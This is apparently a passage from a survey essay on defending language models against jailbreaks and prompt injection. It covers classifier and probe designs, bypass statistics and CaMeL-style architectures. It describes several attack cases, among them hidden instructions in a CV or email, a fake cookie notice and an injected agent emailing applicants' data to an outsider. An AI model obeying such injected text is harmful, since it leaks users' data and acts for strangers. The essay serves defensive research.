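Further testing exposed a weakness in the two-classifier design. Each classifier checked only one side of the conversation, so attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or get an answer whose meaning was clear only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in the context of the question.

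Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. The loss varied so much that Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find methods that reduce performance less.

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, the researchers put a cheap check in front of it. The cheap check examines everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, so it can afford many false alarms. They tested four designs:

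| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Detector inside the model, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing. The refusal rate also fell, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but less of that drop is due to the new design than it seems, because the rebuilt version of the old design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

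The evidence for greater robustness is weaker still because there were so few bypasses. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, chance alone would make the last one look at least this much better about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between tests.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final design, no one found a way to get all eight forbidden questions answered. The one serious bypass drew answers to six or seven of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and this bypass would count as universal by that standard.

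More worryingly, according to a footnote, experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find a universal jailbreak for the third design, although the paid participants had found none. A bounty programme measures only what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend.

### Detectors inside the model

The cheap first check in Anthropic's final design is a probe that reads the model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's estimate that the content is harmful is

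p = σ(w · a + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens before this conversion, so that a single odd word would not count as harmful content.

A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In their final design, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

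Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard because harmful requests look much like ordinary security work. The probes it describes check only the prompt.

The first problem was length. A basic probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so 900 suspicious tokens in a prompt of 900,000 make up only a thousandth of the average. This probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The researchers' preferred probe uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, and missed 3%. Its results varied greatly between tests, as did those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to do the same job:

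| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

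Kramár and colleagues combine such results into one weighted error rate, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. The rate is 2.6% for the probe and 2.0% for Flash. This weighting is sensible for a product, because nearly all of its users are harmless, but readers can't tell from the 2.6% alone that the probe missed two-fifths of the disguised attacks.

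The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error rate was lower than with either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic also has more ambitious tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and uses them in some of its monitors. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He was mainly discussing monitors for misbehaviour by the model itself, so his statement doesn't show that probes for weapons questions are unreliable. The need for monitors that read this internal activity is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

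### How much layers add

Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but the second adds nothing if both make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less often than two separate classifiers did about which jailbreak attempts were harmful. This probably explains why adding a probe helped more than adding another classifier.

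*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, September 2026) is the broadest comparison of layers. Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and 15 defences. The defences either screen the prompt, alter it before the model sees it, or screen the finished exchange. They chose five effective attacks to represent the rest and measured how far each defence reduced those attacks' success on two older models.

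The best single prompt filter reduced attack success by about 80%. A combination of six defences, covering all three stages, reduced it by 97.4%, but also lowered the models' scores for answer quality by about 9% and added roughly two seconds to each answer. On two newer small models, the same combination reduced attack success by 96% and 100%, but raised the refusal rate from zero to about 8% on a set of harmless requests chosen to sound alarming.

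These are good results against attackers who don't know about the defences. Luo and Han chose the attacks by how well they worked on unprotected models and did not adapt them to the defence layers. Many of the image defences that were later broken had also done well in tests of this kind.

### Why one success rate misleads

As with the rapid-response classifier, a low success rate adds up over many attempts. If a safeguard blocks 99% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

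1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same safeguard can therefore have a success rate of 1% or 63% against it, depending on whether the researcher counts attempts or attackers.

Luo and Han's results provide a way to check how far real attempts are from independent. As a baseline, they sent 100 harmful requests to several models with no jailbreak at all, and counted a request as successful if any of its repetitions worked:

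| Tries per request | Vicuna (2023) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 11% | 9% |

For Vicuna, an early open chatbot, a researcher could report almost any success rate from 58% up by choosing the number of tries. For GPT-4o, the rate rose only from 7% after five tries to 11% after 80. It would have reached about 69% if every try on every request had had the same independent chance of success. The model evidently refused most requests nearly every time and answered a few fairly often.

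So the 63% is too high for an attacker who just repeats one request to a model like GPT-4o, though it may be too low for one who adapts after each refusal. Luo and Han make their comparison fair by giving every attack of the same type an equal number of tries. But a success rate for a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how hard it would be to invent a better attack.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

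An alternative measure is how long a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published such times in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse. Breaking those of another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

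This measure is closer to what a defender wants to know, but the 40-fold increase mixes two kinds of work, because the team broke the first system with an attack that was already public and had to invent a new one for the second. The ten minutes cover only looking up and applying a known method. The time an attack takes can therefore fall from hours to minutes once somebody publishes it, and stay there until the developer responds.

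The figures also depend heavily on the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works on AISI's tests, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. He calls the measure "pretty rough".

In 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's final design, nobody found a way to get all eight questions answered. If such discoveries occur at a steady rate, this result is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as one every 580 hours. Fifteen people working full time would spend about that long in a week. Assuming a steady rate is a generous simplification, because an expert is far more likely than a beginner to make such a discovery in an hour.

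Automation makes human hours even harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic had set a goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October 2026, after a comparison with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Once a program does most of the searching, a better measure might be the money spent on the search, or the number of blocked attempts before a success. The second would be especially useful to developers who ban suspicious accounts.

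### Has the worst case improved?

AISI's record of breaking every system it has tested supports Rando and colleagues' view that safeguards have improved mostly against typical attacks, not the best ones. So does a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, cited by Kramár and colleagues, which found that adaptive attacks beat most published defences. Davies thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it", because his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress.

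The disagreement depends partly on whether "worst case" refers to the existence of any universal jailbreak or to the effort the best known attack takes. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so nothing has changed in the first sense, but there has been real progress in the second on a few subjects. An increase from ten minutes to seven hours will probably deter many casual users, but seven hours is less than one working day for a determined expert.

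The progress also seems to come from money and effort spent on safeguards rather than from models becoming more intelligent. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Protection has therefore improved most where companies invested, above all in biology. It has improved much less for models with downloadable weights, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off the other safeguards.

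Even so, AISI sees value in a delay. If the strongest models are well defended for a year or two, governments and companies have that long to prepare before equally capable models without safeguards become cheap and common.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of these claims, because companies can change a closed system without announcing it. If a jailbreak that worked in January fails in June, the company may have retrained the model, added a classifier or blocked that particular jailbreak. Two testers may also face different safeguards on the same day. Luo and Han point out that providers can apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break the rules, as a jailbreak researcher's account does. They left the strongest closed models out of their main tests partly for this reason and partly because their attacks almost never worked on those models. They suggest that companies give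 approved researchers access to versions with safeguards they can control, so that they can repeat a test on the same system and switch off one layer at a time.

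## Prompt injection: enforcing the boundary outside the model

Safeguards against jailbreaks have to treat the user as a possible attacker, but in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. The harm often comes from what an agent does after reading hidden instructions, such as sending a private file to a stranger. People can agree on whether an agent sent a file, and to whom, without deciding which texts are harmful, so a developer can write a rule against such actions and let ordinary software enforce it.

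### Why the model can't enforce the rule itself

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can be completely fixed, because of how language models work. In his example, a recruiter's program tells a model to score a CV and then supplies the CV. The developer sees an instruction followed by data, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, nothing in the model's design marks that line as data the way a parameterised query would.

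He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone can trick into using powers they lack themselves. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that an attacker can make the model attempt anything its tools allow, and limit what those tools do using software that contains no model. One simple version lowers the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger is allowed to do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may be a poor use of a language model.

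Developers have tried to teach models the distinction instead. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 in 2024 on artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction so that it would favour the higher level. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), such training leads models to treat text from the developer and user as more trustworthy than text from tools.

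The ranking is a learned habit, though, and attackers can exploit it by forging the labels that mark text as coming from a trusted source. The ranking can also reverse, and *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests this is partly because search results and program outputs are usually right in the training data, so models learn to believe them.

In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

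Some newer models do better on fixed tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of its attacks without any added defence, but warned that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one filter built to detect injections blocked every attack in a fixed set, but 28% of attacks succeeded once a language model could rewrite them after seeing which ones worked.

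Collecting more attacks may not help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may just repeat the same attack. David C's description is too strong if it means that models treat all text alike, but he is right that training has not produced a boundary developers can rely on.

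### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, puts the boundary in software around the model. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, in which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

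In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting. The plan would look roughly like this:

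```
message = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an answer, which must have the form of an email address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
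4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the rule for sending email, which requires a recipient the user trusts. If the address is already known and trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the quarantined model can't add one. As with a parameterised query, the system fixes the structure of the operation before the attacker's text arrives.

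A subtler injection gives the stranger's address as Bob's. The two-model split would not stop this, because the program is supposed to write to whatever address comes back. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this flaw in Willison's proposal and added the check in step 4 to fix it. The check still fails if the user approves the stranger's address out of habit, and the designers acknowledge that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

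The remedy uses ideas that are decades older than the catalogue of prompt injections, which began around 2022. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) links CaMeL's tracking of data and permissions to computer-security papers from 1977 and 1982. The catalogue gave researchers a reason to apply these ideas to language models.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, which gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging, and hides attacks in the material it reads. CaMeL's designers wrote that their system "effectively solves" this benchmark. Three groups reran the benchmark in 2026. *SecureClaw* (2026) used all of it, *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran it on 15 open models, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran only the banking tasks, on two models.

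| Rerun | Successful attacks on CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw's own defence |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 of 13,935 | 24.9% | 59.4% with no defence |
| Garby and colleagues | 0 of 588 completed runs | 37.5% on both models | 66.7% and 70.8% with CaMeL's data checks off |

Across the reruns, CaMeL stopped almost every attack in the benchmark, but agents using it failed at many tasks they could otherwise do. Part of this loss comes from having to plan before seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the data checks and kept only the fixed plan, and the completion rate on a separate test of multi-step professional tasks still fell by 21.6 percentage points. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners seem to lose less.

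The data checks cause more tasks to fail because some require the agent to act on untrusted information. Even Bob's real address comes from an email, so CaMeL has to interrupt the user unless it already has the address.

Xu and colleagues' result probably overstates CaMeL's drawbacks for leading models, because they tested mostly small ones. With one model, 68% of runs ended without a working program. CaMeL also used about 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent, partly because the models had to keep repairing their programs.

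These failures are at least safe. Another defence, Progent, has the agent's own model write the rules about what it may do, and a mistake in those rules can let an attack through. Progent allowed 676 successful attacks in the same test. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model shouldn't write its own permissions. Their system, CapLite, derives the rules from the tools' documentation and allows an action only if the user's request states whom or what the action affects. None of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, but CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks.

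Garby and colleagues recovered more of the lost usefulness. Their agent can decide, before it reads anything untrusted, to rely on a particular piece of untrusted data. With its checks always on, it completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. This is a good result, but it covers only banking, and each decision to rely on untrusted data gives an attacker a possible way to influence the agent.

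### What an attacker can still do

Both successful attacks on that agent involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill it describes. The attacker replaces the file with a different bill. The agent still follows the user's instructions exactly, so a rule based on where data came from can't block the attacker's bill without blocking every payment based on a file. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case.

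The problem gets worse as the user gives the agent more discretion. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify an action and all its details, requests that leave the details to a document, and requests that tell the agent to do whatever a document asks. Attacks succeeded much more often against the last kind, but an agent is most useful when the user doesn't have to specify everything.

An attacker can also leave the plan intact and falsify the information it uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states formally that an injection cannot add actions to a fixed plan but can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. A summary of hotel reviews, for instance, could still be false.

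This matters more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to prepare for screens it hasn't seen, so in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had it write programs with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But if an attacker put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent could follow its prepared branch for closing cookie notices and click through to the attacker's site.

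Agents that give instructions to other agents create another gap. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent fetched information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. All three used CaMeL. An injection in the database left the first two agents' plans unchanged, but the coordinator pasted the resulting summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

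The same problem arose with SQL injection when a website stored a name safely and later inserted it into a new command. The remedy is also similar. The researchers made agents send instructions and data to each other separately. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

Finally, the tracking software can have flaws. Suppose a program changes a variable only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues found this leak in CaMeL's interpreter, but computer scientists had described the general problem decades earlier. An attacker who can't write the plan would find the leak hard to exploit deliberately. Garby and colleagues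 use computer-checked proofs to avoid such leaks in their own system.

### Six designs for narrower agents

CaMeL tries to protect an assistant that can do many kinds of task. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current models, and ask what useful work a restricted one can do. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs, of which CaMeL is an example of the fifth:

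| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
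| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the planning model handles its answers without seeing them | Change those answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes its plan as a program | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before writing the final answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

The choice depends on the job. An action selector suits a customer-service bot that only has to direct people to the right page, but it would be nearly useless for searching a folder of mixed documents. Map-reduce works better for an assistant that has to find invoices and send them to the accounts department. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the assistant send other files.

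Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would rarely make an email and calendar assistant less useful, because an incoming email shouldn't normally decide what the assistant does next. The reruns of CaMeL suggest this was optimistic, at least for the models tested. A fixed plan also doesn't protect the content of a reply. An attacker's email could lead the assistant to hide private information in its answer using invisible characters, so even a careful user might approve it.

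### Adoption in 2026

Companies have begun to offer this kind of protection, mostly as an option. In May 2026 Microsoft added data labels and checks to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a public bug report containing hidden instructions to publish a file of passwords. The model may follow these instructions and open the file, but the file is labelled "private", so the software then blocks the agent from posting a public comment. By default, the software also keeps the text of the bug report away from the main model.

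Microsoft calls the feature experimental and says that most agents in use still rely on warnings in the prompt or a handwritten list of permitted actions. If a developer forgets to label a source of data, the software treats it as trusted. Safe use therefore depends on developers remembering to label every source. Parameterised queries had a similar weakness before frameworks made them the default, because developers had to remember to use them. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept that.

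OpenAI chose a blunter method for ChatGPT. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that disables tools an attacker could use to send data out and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages. The setting also disables agent mode and deep research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. It reached personal accounts, including free ones, in June 2026, though OpenAI says most people don't need it. Willison (2026) quotes the company's warning that an injection can still affect the accuracy of an answer.

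Agents without such limits remain exposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that in July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One of the targets was Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

### Why this doesn't work for jailbreaks

CaMeL needs a trusted request to plan from. In a jailbreak, the request is the attack, so a system that followed its plan perfectly would do what the attacker wanted. Tracking data doesn't help either, because the tags record which documents a value came from and who may read it, but a model that explains how to make a nerve agent may be using only what it learned in training.

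The same limit appears within prompt injection when the harm is the text itself. In 20 of AgentDojo's 949 combinations of task and attack, the attacker only wants a certain sentence to appear in the agent's answer. Xu and colleagues left these out of their count of successful attacks because CapLite offers no defence against them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a customer who tricks a furniture shop's chatbot into saying something embarrassing and then posts a screenshot. One of their solutions is to accept only requests that resemble those on an approved list, which would also block harmless questions nobody had anticipated.

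Some of this protection also works against jailbreaks when the agent has to act to cause harm. A customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to cancel someone else's order, but the ordering system can still require that person's login details. Weapons instructions do the damage as soon as the user reads them, so the developer has to judge the text before the user sees it.
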